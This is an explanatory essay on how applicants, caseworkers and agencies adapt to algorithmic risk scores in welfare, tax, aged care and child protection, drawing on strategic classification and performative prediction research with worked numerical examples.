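# How caseworkers and applicants adapt their behaviour to algorithmic risk scores

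## Where a risk score enters a benefits, tax or child protection decision

When an older Australian seeks government-funded help at home, an assessor asks about things like mobility, memory and continence and enters the answers into a form called the Integrated Assessment Tool. An algorithm then assigns a level of support. HelloCare's *Aged Care Minister claims algorithm doesn’t replace assessors* (2026) reports that one assessor told a Facebook group of home care workers about adjusting those entries to get clients a better result. The assessor recorded only what the person could or could not do, and took no account of help from family or friends.

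This is thin evidence. HelloCare, an aged care news site, does not name the assessor and is openly hostile to the tool, and the words it quotes directly are about other assessors whose information is not "clinically accurate". But the situation is ordinary. The assessor had a view of what the client needed and almost no way left to act on it except through the entries. In papers that the Australian Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026) released under freedom of information law, officials told assessors not to use an override (a worker's decision that departs from the one the score recommends) to move a client from one level of ongoing home support to another.

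Some public agencies use risk scores to decide, or help decide, whom they pay, check or investigate. A risk score is a number, computed from recorded data, that ranks people or cases by the predicted chance of some outcome, such as a claim being fraudulent or a child having to leave home. Agencies use scores because they have far more cases than staff to look into them, and because two officials with the same file often reach different answers. Once something valuable depends on the score, applicants and caseworkers have a reason to change what goes into it. Two bodies of theory deal with this: strategic classification, which is about people who spend effort or money changing their data to get a better decision, and performative prediction, which is about predictions that change the data or outcomes they are about. Field researchers study the same problem by looking at what applicants and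 caseworkers do.

### Five kinds of score

Officials use eligibility scores to decide who gets into a programme. Where they cannot verify incomes, they often rely on a proxy means test, a formula that estimates a household's poverty from visible traits such as housing and assets, so a household that wants the benefit gains by looking poorer. According to Rodríguez, Sánchez and Álvarez-Arango, Colombia's Sisbén III scored households from 0 (poorest) to 100 using a survey of housing quality, durable goods, access to utilities, and human capital such as schooling.

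Needs assessments determine how much support a person gets. Examples are the Australian tool and the Child and Adolescent Needs and Strengths assessment (CANS). The Wisconsin Department of Children and Families' *Child & Adolescent Needs & Strengths (CANS) and Rate Setting F.A.Q* (2018) describes CANS as determining a foster child's level of need and, from that, a suitable type of placement. CANS also helps set the payment to the foster home. The client, the carer and a sympathetic worker may all want the score to move in the same direction, and only the budget holder wants the opposite.

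A proxy means test and a needs assessment estimate a present condition rather than predict an event. They belong with risk scores here because they also turn recorded data into a number that money depends on.

Fraud and error scores rank claims by the chance that something is wrong with them. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions uses a model to score requests for advances of Universal Credit, the country's main working-age benefit. New claimants can request an advance to cover bills before their first payment arrives. The department's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025) reports 1.4 million such advances in 2024–25, worth £0.8 billion, and puts fraud and error among them at between zero and £60 million. It describes the model as the department's only machine learning model in live service at scale. New Zealand's Ministry of Social Development, by contrast, stated in *Official Information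 Act request* (2026) that it used no AI models or automated systems to detect benefit fraud.

Audit selection scores serve the same purpose for tax returns as fraud scores do for claims. A tax authority ranks returns by how likely an audit is to find unpaid tax, or by how much it expects to find, and audits the highest-ranked returns. Much of the input is what the taxpayer chooses to declare. The rest comes from employers, banks and others who report to the authority separately, and the taxpayer cannot change it.

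Child protection agencies use screening scores to rank reports of suspected maltreatment when deciding which to investigate (screen in) and which to close without an investigation (screen out). The family presumably wants a low score and the person who made the report may well want a high one, but neither fills in the form.

### One report, from facts to retraining

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has used a screening score since 2016. In an invented case, a school nurse phones the county about a nine-year-old who keeps coming to class hungry and whose mother has a new boyfriend living in the flat.

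The chain begins with the facts of what happens in that home. Only the family can change those, and it has much to gain from doing so whether or not anyone computes a score. But some of the relevant facts are old. The county's modellers drew on about 800 items in administrative records, including earlier child welfare referrals. A parent cannot undo a referral from six years ago but can keep the file from growing, for instance by avoiding public services.

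The nurse who calls also chooses what to report. A caller who wants somebody to visit can dwell on the worst day, and one who fears how an investigation would affect the family can leave things out. A relative in a custody dispute has other motives.

Next, a call screener turns the caller's account into data. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services says that screeners check the information with the caller and against official sources, add other relevant people in the household, and match names to the county's data warehouse. Whether the screener adds a parent's boyfriend, for example, matters because his history may then count towards the score. A screener might choose whom to add so that the record fits their own reading of the call, or simply to save time.

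The tool now computes a score from 1 to 20. Hotline staff cannot alter the formula, but its designers have changed it. The first version predicted both a further referral and a child's removal from home. The county later dropped the referral prediction because a high score on it could reflect something other than serious abuse or neglect. Designers stand to benefit from a model that performs well on their own measures and that they can defend in public.

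Management separately decides how the score is presented to the screener. When the score is 18 to 20 and the household has a child under 16, the screener sees a "high-risk protocol" notice instead of a number, and the software presets the decision to screen in. When the score is 1 to 12 and every child is at least seven, the screener sees a "low-risk protocol" notice, and the preset is to screen out. Suppose the nurse's report scores 10. If the nine-year-old is the only child listed, the default is to screen it out. If the screener also lists a five-year-old cousin who lives there on weekdays, the low-risk default disappears, even if the score stays at 10. The entry is truthful, and a screener worried about the case would have good reason to ask about cousins.

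The UK's Department for Work and Pensions uses a model to flag requests for benefit advances for review. According to the department's public record of the model, reviewers do not see a risk rating and are not told that the model referred the request. The department also mixes in control cases so that reviewers cannot infer this from the referral alone.

In Allegheny County, people still make the decision. Intake supervisors can override either preset, and the county reports that they do so regularly. A supervisor who closes a report despite a high-risk notice will have to explain that choice if the child comes to harm, while a needless investigation burdens the family heavily but the supervisor rather little.

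The outcome is recorded after the decision. For the Allegheny tool, it is whether a judge orders the child's removal from home within two years of the report. Investigators and later caseworkers never see the score, so it can't sway them directly. The British system separates the score from the outcome less strictly. A flag counts as correct when the staff member who reviewed it refused to pay, so the outcome is itself an official's judgement. If nobody reviews an advance, there is usually no record of whether the claim was honest. This is an example of selective labels, where outcomes exist only for the cases someone chose to act on or check.

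Last, the agency may retrain the model on newer records. The original Allegheny model was built from nearly 77,000 referrals made between 2010 and 2014, before screeners had scores. A model trained on later years also learns from what callers, screeners and supervisors did once scores were in use. The British department retrains its model when performance drops significantly or when a fairness assessment finds statistical disparities between groups, and analysts and managers decide what counts as a significant drop or a disparity. The retrained model looks sound on current data, but it is harder to tell whether that is because it tracks fraud or because it tracks reviewers' habits.

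### Four responses that are easy to confuse

People who write about "gaming the algorithm" often run together four things that happen at different points in this chain.

One is a real change in conduct. A taxpayer starts declaring cash income, or a parent gets treatment for an addiction. Not every real change is a welcome one. A family that puts off buying a refrigerator to stay under a proxy means test's cutoff has really changed how it lives, and is no poorer in the sense the formula is after. (Theorists separate gaming from improvement to deal with such cases.)

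In false or selective reporting, people change what they report without changing what they do. A family might buy a refrigerator and move it to a cousin's house on the day of the survey, or a claimant might leave a partner off the form. The official who records the information may not know that it is false or incomplete.

Officials can adapt to a scoring system by altering the data they enter. In Wisconsin, a worker rates each item on the Child and Adolescent Needs and Strengths (CANS) assessment from 0 to 3. For older children, the Wisconsin Department of Children and Families calculates the supplement to the foster care payment by adding up certain items rated 2 or 3 and multiplying the total by a set rate. A rating of 1 on one of these items adds nothing, so a worker who changes a 1 to a 2 raises the payment.

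The honest rating is not always obvious. Asked about foster parents whose own efforts keep a child's behaviour in check, the Wisconsin Department of Children and Families advised workers to describe the child and not "the child in services", and to take account of any necessary intervention that masks a need. By that standard, the Australian assessor who left out family help was close to correct practice, though the same rating could count as manipulation under another agency's guidance.

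Finally, workers can keep every entry accurate but change the workflow around the score. They can wait a month before an assessment, send a client down a pathway where the score has less influence, or ignore the score. They can also rerun the tool. Allegheny County said some of its screeners did this with slightly different data to work out how the tool calculated scores. Australian officials have since made reruns part of the official process. The Medical Republic's *IAT ‘fix’ labelled workaround as DoHDA adds post-assessment editing* reported from training materials that, from 29 June 2026, the delegate who makes the formal decision could return a finished assessment for amendment and then see both the original and revised results. This lets the assessor correct an omission, and both the assessor and the delegate can see whether the correction changed the level.

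Applicants, interviewers and offices can each change risk scores in ways that leave the same pattern in the data. Suppose 40 households score one point on the favourable side of a cutoff and only 10 score one point on the other side. Researchers call such an unnatural pile-up bunching, and it is good evidence that someone acted to change the scores. But the households may have sold assets or lied about them, an interviewer may have adjusted the answers, or an office may have rerun near-miss cases until they passed. Auditing applicants will achieve little if the interviewers were responsible.

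### The terms of prediction

Training data are the past cases a model learns from. An agency might have 10,000 old benefit claims, all checked by staff. Each claim has a label, which is the recorded outcome the model is meant to predict. In this example, the label is 1 for the 500 claims with a confirmed overpayment and 0 for the other 9,500. Training searches the claims for patterns that go with a label of 1.

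Training data are rarely tidy, because they come from people at work. The Australian algorithm was based on 22,002 assessments from a 2023 trial. The consultancy Taylor Fry, which reviewed the data for the Australian Department of Health, Disability and Ageing, found that assessors rarely used the memory and cognition tests in the first half of the trial, until the department wrote to remind them.

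Now let the agency score 1,000 new claims from 0 to 100, and suppose that 50 of them really do contain an overpayment. The cutoff is the score at which the decision changes, in this case the score from which staff check a claim. A false positive is a correct claim that the agency flags. A false negative is an overpaid claim that it lets through. Two possible cutoffs might give these results:

| Cutoff | Claims flagged | Overpaid claims caught | False positives | False negatives |
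|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 100 | 30 | 70 | 20 |
| 60 | 250 | 42 | 208 | 8 |

The lower cutoff catches 12 more overpayments but leads to 138 more needless checks. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does and who bears it, so no statistic can settle the question. For a child protection hotline, a false positive means investigating a family when there is nothing to find, and a false negative means leaving a child in danger.

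The area under the curve, or AUC, measures how well a score ranks cases without reference to any particular cutoff. The curve plots the share of overpaid claims caught against the share of correct claims flagged as the cutoff moves. The AUC equals the chance that a randomly chosen overpaid claim scores higher than a randomly chosen correct one, with ties counting half. An AUC of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. If two overpaid claims score 90 and 55, and three correct claims score 70, 40 and 20, there are six pairs of one overpaid and one correct claim. The overpaid claim scores higher in every pair except 55 against 70, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

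If the claimant with a score of 55 learns to phrase an answer differently and the score drops to 35, the overpaid claim has the higher score in only four pairs and the AUC falls to about 0.67. If the honest claimant with a score of 70 learns to fill in the form properly and the score drops to 50, the AUC rises to 1. The formula does not change in either case, so an AUC measured before launch reflects both the formula and how people behaved at the time.

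### Where opinion divides

Researchers disagree about how much people adapt to risk scores. To change a score on purpose, a person has to know roughly what affects it, be able to change that, and care enough to try. Some theorists assume that people normally meet these conditions whenever the stakes are high. Others doubt that a hungry claimant or an overworked screener plans this way, and expect most entries to be as accurate or as careless as they were before scores were introduced.

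People who agree that adaptation happens still disagree about whether it does harm. The Australian assessor may have been correcting a blunt formula for somebody who needed the help. But the department describes aged care funding as limited, so a higher level for one client can mean a longer wait for another whose assessor recorded everything accurately. *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the Australian government, recommended a law that would let delegates replace a clinically inappropriate result. An official override would be visible in the records, unlike an answer adjusted to change the result. The article also says the government expects to open a review route for exceptional circumstances in January 2027.

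The remaining dispute is over whether anyone can measure adaptation. Agencies store what somebody entered but seldom have a record of what was true. Reviewing randomly chosen cases, whatever their score, gets nearer to the truth, but it takes staff time and puts people nobody suspects under scrutiny. Even then, the reviewer may be looking at the same altered file. The Ombudsman's investigation did not establish how often the Australian tool gives a wrong result, so nobody can yet say whether the assessor's adjustments made its results better or worse.

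## The view that people will game any score that matters

Many economists and computer scientists would find the Australian assessor's conduct unsurprising. They hold a view, older than machine learning, that once an agency uses a number to decide who gets money or a visit from an investigator, somebody will look for the easiest way to change the number. They would expect a score that worked well on old records to get worse after launch if the agency ignores this.

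### Goodhart, Lucas and Campbell

In the early 1970s, central banks began setting targets for the money supply to control inflation. Each country tended to choose the measure of money that had tracked national income most steadily. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the breakdown seemed worst for the measures that the banks had chosen. Charles Goodhart, an adviser at the Bank of England, told a conference in Sydney that an observed pattern in the statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". In *Goodhart's law* (2018), he calls this a humorous, throwaway line that rested on limited observation. The popular version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", appears to come from Marilyn Strathern in 1997, according to Central Banking's *Lifetime achievement Charles Goodhart*.

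The economist Robert Lucas made the fuller argument in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976). Governments were comparing policies using large statistical models of the economy. Forecasters fitted a model to past data, then assumed that its estimates of how people behave would stay the same under a new policy. But those estimates describe decisions that people made while expecting the old policy, and people decide differently when the policy changes. For example, people base their spending largely on the income they expect over many years. If a government announces a one-year tax surcharge, they will cut their spending by less than a model fitted to ordinary changes in income predicts.

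Lucas thought that outsiders could predict people's responses only when the government followed a rule that people knew. He wrote that policy makers who want to forecast how citizens will react "must take the latter into their confidence".

Goodhart considers his own law a little broader. Authorities that have set a target want to show they have met it, so they may ignore others' manipulation of the figures. Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who studied how to evaluate social programmes, similarly argued that the more a society relies on a number for its decisions, the more people will corrupt the number, and the more the number will distort the work it is meant to monitor. In Texarkana, schools hired contractors to teach children who had fallen behind, and paid the contractors according to the children's gains on a test. The contractors taught the answers to questions on the test.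 Some police departments, under pressure to solve a larger share of crimes, put off recording a complaint until they had solved it.

Campbell admitted that his evidence was mostly anecdotal. It's still useful here because it was mostly staff who corrupted the numbers, and staff also enter the data in home care and child protection.

### A game between the agency and the applicant

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) turned Goodhart's remark into a mathematical model. It starts from the finding that children do better at school when their parents own more books. If a school used this finding to select pupils, parents would soon buy books they didn't read to improve their children's chances of admission.

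In the model, the agency publishes a rule f, which assigns a decision to every possible set of data. A person whose true data are x can present other data, y, at a cost c(x, y). The person chooses the y that maximises f(y) − c(x, y), the value of the decision minus the cost. Somebody who already qualifies changes nothing. Anybody else presents the lowest-cost y that would qualify if the decision is worth more than that cost. The agency wants to make the right decision about x but sees only y. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) treats this game as a special case of performative prediction.

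The agency moves first, in what economists call a Stackelberg game, because it has to commit to a rule. A ministry writes regulations and trains interviewers long before any household answers a question, and it can't rewrite the rule for each household. Everyone else can then respond to the rule, but an agency that knows how hard manipulation is can predict those responses and choose a rule that gives the right results once people have responded. This is close to Lucas's point that people react predictably to a rule they can see.

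Suppose an agency gives a benefit worth 100 to households with a poverty score of 47 or below, and there are ten households at every score from 1 upwards. A household can make itself look poorer than it is, at a cost of 10 for each point it takes off its score. A household at 50 would pay 30 to get 100, so it lowers its score. One at 57 would pay 100 and just break even. Hardt and colleagues assume that people who only break even don't change their scores, but this example assumes they do, which makes it tidier and shifts the figures by just one point. All 100 households between 48 and 57 therefore lower their scores to 47 and collect a benefit that the agency did not intend for them.

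The agency can respond by lowering the cutoff to 37. Households can still move up to ten points, so those between 38 and 47 lower their scores to 37 and qualify. A household at 48 would have to pay 110, so it doesn't try. The benefit now goes to exactly the households the agency wanted to reach, even though many of the scores are false.

Hardt and colleagues show that an agency can do nearly this well whenever the cost of a move equals the cost of being in the new position minus the cost of being in the old one. The book example has this form, because a family with 50 books that wants 100 pays for 50 more. Their algorithm tries different cutoffs on past cases with known labels, works out who could afford to reach each cutoff, and keeps the one that leads to the fewest mistakes. For costs in general, even getting close to the best rule is NP-hard, which means computer scientists know of no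 fast method and doubt that there is one.

They also tried the method on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. The method classified reviews more accurately than a standard one, even when there was only a little gaming and the cost function they assumed for spammers was partly wrong. But they built that function themselves, so the experiment shows how well the method works when people game it and very little about how much gaming there is.

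### Who pays for the stricter cutoff

The cutoff of 37 is unfair to honest households. A household at 42 is as poor as the agency requires, but it now gets nothing unless it hides five points' worth of possessions. The table shows what happens to the 100 households nearest to each side of the original line, including at a compromise cutoff of 42.

| Cutoff | Ineligible households admitted | Spent on manipulation by ineligible households | Spent on manipulation by eligible households |
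|---|---|---|---|
| 47 | 100 | 5,500 | 0 |
| 42 | 50 | 4,000 | 1,500 |
| 37 | 0 | 0 | 5,500 |

The total spent on manipulation is the same in every row, but as the agency gets more accurate, the spending shifts from households that shouldn't qualify to households that should.

*The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2018) defines the social burden as the average cost that deserving people must bear to get the right decision. In the example, averaged over all 470 eligible households, it rises from zero to about 3 at a cutoff of 42 and about 12 at a cutoff of 37. Milli and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of costs, the social burden must rise if an agency tightens its cutoff and becomes more accurate than it would be with the cutoff that is best when nobody games. Earlier theorists had mostly considered either ignoring gaming or maximising accuracy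 whatever the burden. Milli and colleagues think the right choice usually lies in between, which seems correct for a poverty benefit, because the people who bear the burden are by definition those with the least to spare.

So far every household has paid the same price for a false point, which is unlikely in practice. One family may have a cousin who works at the town hall, while another can't read the form. If the household at 42 pays 50 a point, reaching 37 would cost it 250, so it goes without the benefit of 100 that it should have had.

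The agency can't fix this by moving the cutoff. The perfect cutoff is 37 for households that pay 10 a point, but 45 for those that pay 50 a point, because they can afford to move only two points. With a cutoff of 41, low-cost households between 48 and 51 are wrongly admitted and high-cost households between 44 and 47 are wrongly rejected. *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan, 2018) proves that when the agency has to apply one rule to both groups, any cutoff worth considering wrongly admits only people from the low-cost group and wrongly rejects only people from the high-cost group.

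Subsidising the high-cost group may not make it better off. Suppose the agency will not exclude anybody eligible, so it sets the cutoff at 45. It then funds advisers who reduce the high-cost group's cost per point from 50 to 20. These households can now move their scores five points, so the agency can tighten the cutoff to 42, making fewer mistakes while still excluding nobody eligible. But a high-cost household at 44, which used to qualify for free, now pays 40, and one at 47 still pays 100. No household in either group is better off. Hu and colleagues show that such cases exist, but they don't claim that every subsidy has this effect.

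### When a changed score is a good thing

Some responses to an agency's rule improve the thing the score is meant to measure, while gaming changes only the data. The model so far treats both as deception. A parent who gets treatment for an addiction in order to look safer to a child protection agency is also responding to the agency's rule, but in a way the agency should welcome.

In *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018) ask when an evaluator can get people to improve rather than game the score. Their main example is a student who can study, cheat on the test or copy the homework, while the teacher sees only the two marks. Suppose an hour of study adds 3 points to each mark, an hour of cheating adds 4 to the test, and an hour of copying adds 4 to the homework. If only the test counts, the student cheats. If both marks count equally,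 an hour of study adds 6 points in total and an hour of cheating or copying adds 4, so the student studies. But if cheating and copying each add 7 an hour, half an hour of each adds 3.5 to both marks, which beats studying however the teacher weights them. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, in general, an evaluator can encourage the effort it wants unless people can swap that effort for something else that raises the marks by more. They also prove that if some sensible rule works, a weighted sum of the marks works too.

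The distinction between gaming and improvement is hard to apply to eligibility scores. A household that turns down work to stay under the cutoff really has become poorer, but no ministry wants to encourage that change. A similar problem arises in child protection. Kleinberg and Raghavan cite Virginia Eubanks's worry that when a child welfare risk tool counts a family's use of food stamps or public housing, families may avoid those services for fear of a high score. Avoiding them wouldn't deceive anybody, but it could leave families hungrier.

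It's also hard for an agency to know which responses are improvements. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, imagine a software company that favours applicants who contribute to open-source projects. Contributing may make people better programmers, or good programmers may just be more likely to contribute, in which case applicants who contribute more to get the job don't improve. The company's past records could look the same either way. Similarly, if parents who keep their children's medical appointments are less likely to lose custody, the appointments may be protecting the children, or organised parents may be more likely both to keep appointments and to keep custody. A score that rewards attendance makes children safer only if the appointments protect them.

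Miller and colleagues define the improvement from a rule as the average true outcome after people respond to it, minus the average before. They prove that finding rules with a positive improvement is at least as hard as discovering which features cause the outcome. Dropping every non-causal feature does not avoid this problem, because the easiest way to change a symptom is sometimes to change its cause, in which case a rule based on the symptom can still do good. A model can predict very well without anybody knowing these causes, so its accuracy at launch does not show what behaviour the score will encourage.

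Gaming can also make a score less informative where there is no cutoff. If every household took ten points off, the agency could still rank them correctly. But suppose a household at 50 can take off 15 points and a poorer one at 40 can take off only two. They then score 35 and 38, which ranks them in the wrong order, and the score now partly measures skill at manipulation. Hu and colleagues note that the economists Alex Frankel and Navin Kartik likewise separate what people would naturally do from their ability to game. In a later paper, *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (2019), Frankel and Kartik find that data become less informative the more strongly decisions depend on them. A decision maker should therefore commit to using the data less than it is tempted to, for instance by phasing a benefit out gradually.

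### What the sceptics say

The household in the example knows the formula, its own score, the cutoff and the cost of a false point. Real households often know none of these. Suppose a family knows only that its score is somewhere between 48 and 87, with every value equally likely. Each false point costs 10 and adds a one-in-forty chance of gaining a benefit worth 100. That chance is worth only 2.5, so the family shouldn't add even one false point. Its lack of knowledge is enough to stop the gaming, even though the benefit is as large as before.

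Changing the data can also be much harder than the theorists' examples suggest. Buying books and leaving them unread is cheap, but a family that wants to look poorer can't easily replace a brick wall with a mud one before the interviewer arrives, and if it sells its refrigerator, it has to live without one. People can't change some data at all, such as an old child welfare referral or the wages an employer reports to the tax office.

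Agencies can also deter false answers by checking them. Suppose a household can gain a benefit of 100 by lying, without effort or expense. If the agency checks one household in five, takes back the benefit from any that lied and fines it another 400, the expected loss from lying is a fifth of 500, or 100, which cancels the gain. And many people dislike lying to officials, whatever their chance of being caught.

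Theorists concede much of this. Milli and colleagues write that "it is unlikely individuals actually play best-response solutions", meaning the perfectly calculated moves that the model assumes. *Causal Strategic Classification* (2023) describes the literature as "far from being applicable in real social settings". Miller and colleagues make a weaker assumption. Their main results hold if people get a fixed fraction of the best possible payoff, which allows for imperfect responses but not for people who never think about the rule.

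The best answer to the sceptics is that applicants don't act alone. Once one adviser, local politician or experienced caseworker works out which answers matter, hundreds of people can use that knowledge. Allegheny County's screeners were rerunning their tool to learn how it worked. An official can also avoid most of the trouble an applicant would face in changing a score. A family has to get rid of the refrigerator or hide it, while an interviewer only has to leave a box unticked. The sceptics' case is therefore much stronger for a claimant filling in an obscure form at home than for an office that uses the same form every day. Still, the model implies gaming only when somebody also understands the score and can change it with less trouble than the change is worth, so "any score that matters" is an overstatement.

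Newer models cover people who don't fully know the scoring rule. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) had already replaced the published rule with people's own guess at it. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) allows for people who misread the rule or don't know which of their actions affect which features. In *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025), people can't see the current rule and respond to a weighted mix of past ones, as a claimant might copy an answer that worked for a neighbour last year. In *Partial Fairness Awareness* (2026), people hold beliefs about which of several rules is in force. They make the change with the best expected payoff, see what the agency decides and revise their beliefs before the next round. If people learn this way, not knowing the rule may only delay gaming,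 because each decision reveals something about it.

The agency's cutoff of 37 is right only while a false point costs 10, and the agency may also not know how long that will last. *Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty* (2026) deals with an agency that doesn't know how its present rule will change the cost of gaming later. Suppose the stricter cutoff sends so many families to paid form-fillers that the business grows and the price falls to 5 a point. Households can then afford to lower their scores by 20 points, so everybody up to 57 qualifies again, and eligible households above 37 still have to pay to qualify.

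### What one should observe

If people game scores that matter, records from real programmes should resemble the example, where the cutoff is 47 and 110 households have that score, with none between 48 and 57. Gaming a score is harder for some households than for others, so the gap should be partly filled, but scores should still bunch clearly on the favourable side of the cutoff. Researchers have looked for such bunching in eligibility data from Colombia and Indonesia. The bunching should appear only once people have had time to learn the cutoff, move if the agency moves the cutoff, and be larger where more money is at stake.

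The changes should also be concentrated in answers that nobody verifies, while figures that come straight from an employer or a bank should hardly move. If caseworkers are responsible, the pattern should differ between offices or between individual workers who serve similar clients, a difference that would be unlikely if the clients were acting alone.

Researchers need a second measure, with no reward attached, to tell gaming from real change. A separate survey of what households eat and spend should show that those that scored 47 by hiding possessions are better off than those that scored 47 honestly. Gaming should also make the score a less accurate measure of poverty over time, especially near the cutoff.

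A smooth spread of scores would be strong evidence against this view if the cutoff was well known, the benefit was large and nobody checked the answers. It would be much weaker evidence if hardly anyone knew the cutoff.

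## The view that a score changes the outcomes it predicts

A score can change the outcomes it predicts even if nobody tries to game it, because agencies act on it. Suppose a child protection agency sends support workers to the families with the highest scores, and the visits help. Fewer of those families then come to harm than the model predicted. The predictions may have been right about what would have happened without the visits, but they will look wrong when compared with next year's records.

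In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that nobody could forecast an economy reliably, because people would act on any forecast they trusted and so change the result. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) describes the reply that Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon gave in 1954. Suppose a graph shows the published prediction along the bottom and the outcome it leads to up the side, both running from 0 to 1. If the curve runs from the left edge to the right without a break, it must touch the diagonal somewhere, and there the prediction equals the outcome. So at least one forecast would remain correct after publication, though the argument gives no practical way to find it.

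### A model and the data it produces

Machine learning usually assumes that the source of the data stays the same whichever model an agency uses. The trainer looks for the model with the lowest average loss, which measures how far predictions are from outcomes. Squared loss, for example, is the square of the difference between a prediction and the outcome. If a model predicts a 0.3 chance of harm, the squared loss is 0.49 when harm occurs (an outcome of 1) and 0.09 when it doesn't (an outcome of 0).

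The paper that founded the field, *Performative Prediction* by Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), drops the assumption of a fixed source. If θ stands for a model's settings, D(θ) is the data that result once an agency uses that model, including both people's features and their outcomes. The performative risk of a model is its expected loss on the data it produces:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], where each case z comes from D(θ).

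The settings θ appear twice because the model both makes the predictions and helps produce the cases on which the agency judges them. A model can therefore be good in two senses. A performatively stable model is the best fit to the data its own use produces, so retraining on that data does not change it. A performatively optimal model has the lowest performative risk of any model, when each is judged on the data its own use produces.

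An agency can test for stability by collecting data while a model is in use and checking whether a new model would fit those data better. It can't test for optimality this way, because the data don't show what would have happened under a different model. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, where people hear nothing that contradicts what they already believe.

### Retraining until nothing changes

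In a hypothetical example, a large group of similar families all get the same score θ, and the agency sends them preventive visits in proportion to the score. Without visits, 40% of the families would come to harm, and each extra 0.1 on the score brings enough visits to cut that share by five percentage points. The true rate of harm is therefore 0.4 − 0.5θ. For simplicity, we assume the agency learns every family's outcome.

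The agency trains its first model on records from before the visits began, so the model predicts a harm rate of 0.40. The visits then bring the rate down to 0.20. Under squared loss the best single prediction is the average outcome, so retraining gives a score of 0.20. A lower score means fewer visits, and harm rises to 0.30. With further retraining, the scores are 0.30, 0.25 and 0.275, and they settle near 0.267, where the prediction and the true rate agree. The original model was right about families who got no visits, though somebody who looked only at the first year's results might think it had predicted twice the true risk.

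Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining settles down like this under conditions on three quantities. The sensitivity, ε, is the most the data can move per unit of change in the model, where movement is measured by how much probability has to shift and how far. The strong convexity of the loss, γ, is how sharply the loss curves upwards on either side of the best model. The smoothness of the loss, β, limits how fast its slope can change as the data change. If ε < γ/β, retraining converges to a single stable model from any starting point, and each round multiplies the distance to that model by at most εβ/γ.

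Roughly, changing the model changes the data, which shifts the next model, and the curvature of the loss limits the size of that shift. In the example, squared loss has γ = β = 2 and the sensitivity is 0.5, so the distance to the stable score halves with each update, from 0.133 to 0.067, 0.033 and 0.017. An agency never quite reaches the stable model, but the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that it can stop once the updates are small enough.

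### Why the lowest loss comes from a miscalibrated score

A score is calibrated if it matches how often the outcome occurs, so that 30% of the families who score 0.3 come to harm. The stable score of 0.267 is calibrated, but another score has a lower loss. If the true rate is p, the expected squared loss of predicting θ is p(1 − θ)² + (1 − p)θ², which simplifies to p − 2pθ + θ². Substituting p = 0.4 − 0.5θ gives a performative risk of 0.4 − 1.3θ + 2θ², which is lowest at θ = 0.325.

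| Score | True rate of harm | Squared loss | |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.267 | 0.267 | 0.196 | Stable |
| 0.325 | 0.2375 | 0.189 | Lowest loss |
| 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.200 | First model |
| 0.80 | 0 | 0.640 | No harm |

The best model by this measure predicts harm to 32.5% of families when 23.75% come to harm. Overstating the risk brings more visits, which make harm rarer, and an outcome that almost never happens is easier to predict than one that happens a quarter of the time. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish learning (fitting present conditions) from steering (moving people towards conditions that are easier to predict). Raising the prediction from 26.7% to 32.5% adds about 0.003 to the loss by worsening the fit to present conditions, but steering lowers the loss by about 0.010.

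Perdomo and colleagues also prove that stable and optimal models are at most 2Lε/γ apart, where L limits how much the loss can change with the data. In the example, this limit is 0.5 and the actual gap is about 0.06.

Steering happens to help these families. About 29 fewer in every thousand come to harm than under the stable score. But if the agency cared only about harm and visits cost nothing, it would set the score at 0.80, even though that would be a very inaccurate forecast. An agency has to decide whether the score should describe risk or allocate help, because the best score for one purpose may be poor for the other.

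### When the response is too strong

Now suppose the visits are more effective, so that the rate of harm is 0.4 − 1.25θ, or zero if that is negative. With a first score of 0.40, the visits prevent all harm. The retrained model predicts zero, the agency stops visiting, and 40% of families come to harm. The next model predicts 0.40 again, and the agency alternates between visiting and not visiting for as long as it keeps retraining the model.

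A stable score exists, at about 0.178, but retraining moves the score away from it. Starting from 0.20, the score goes to 0.15, 0.21, 0.13 and 0.23, and the swings widen until they again run from 0 to 0.40. The response coefficient (the change in the outcome per unit of score) now exceeds 1 in magnitude, so the sensitivity is greater than γ/β and the theorem no longer applies. Perdomo and colleagues show that retraining can also fail if the loss lacks either of the other two properties.

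One remedy is to hold the scores down. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, studies outcomes with one part that the model can't affect and another that changes in proportion to the prediction, as the rate of harm does here. Adding a penalty of δθ² to the loss divides each retrained score by 1 + δ. With δ = 1, the strong response of 1.25 is effectively halved to 0.625, and the scores settle at about 0.123. The true rate of harm is then 0.246. If every group of families responds equally strongly, the penalised model still ranks them correctly, but a caseworker who read its score as a probability would underestimate the danger by half.

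### Harm that visits prevent and findings that checks produce

The visits make the agency's prediction self-defeating, because acting on it makes it less likely to come true. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives the example of a patient who is predicted to be likely to return to hospital but stays out because of the extra care that follows. A prediction is self-fulfilling if acting on it makes it more likely to come true. The paper's example is a forecast of death that leads doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment.

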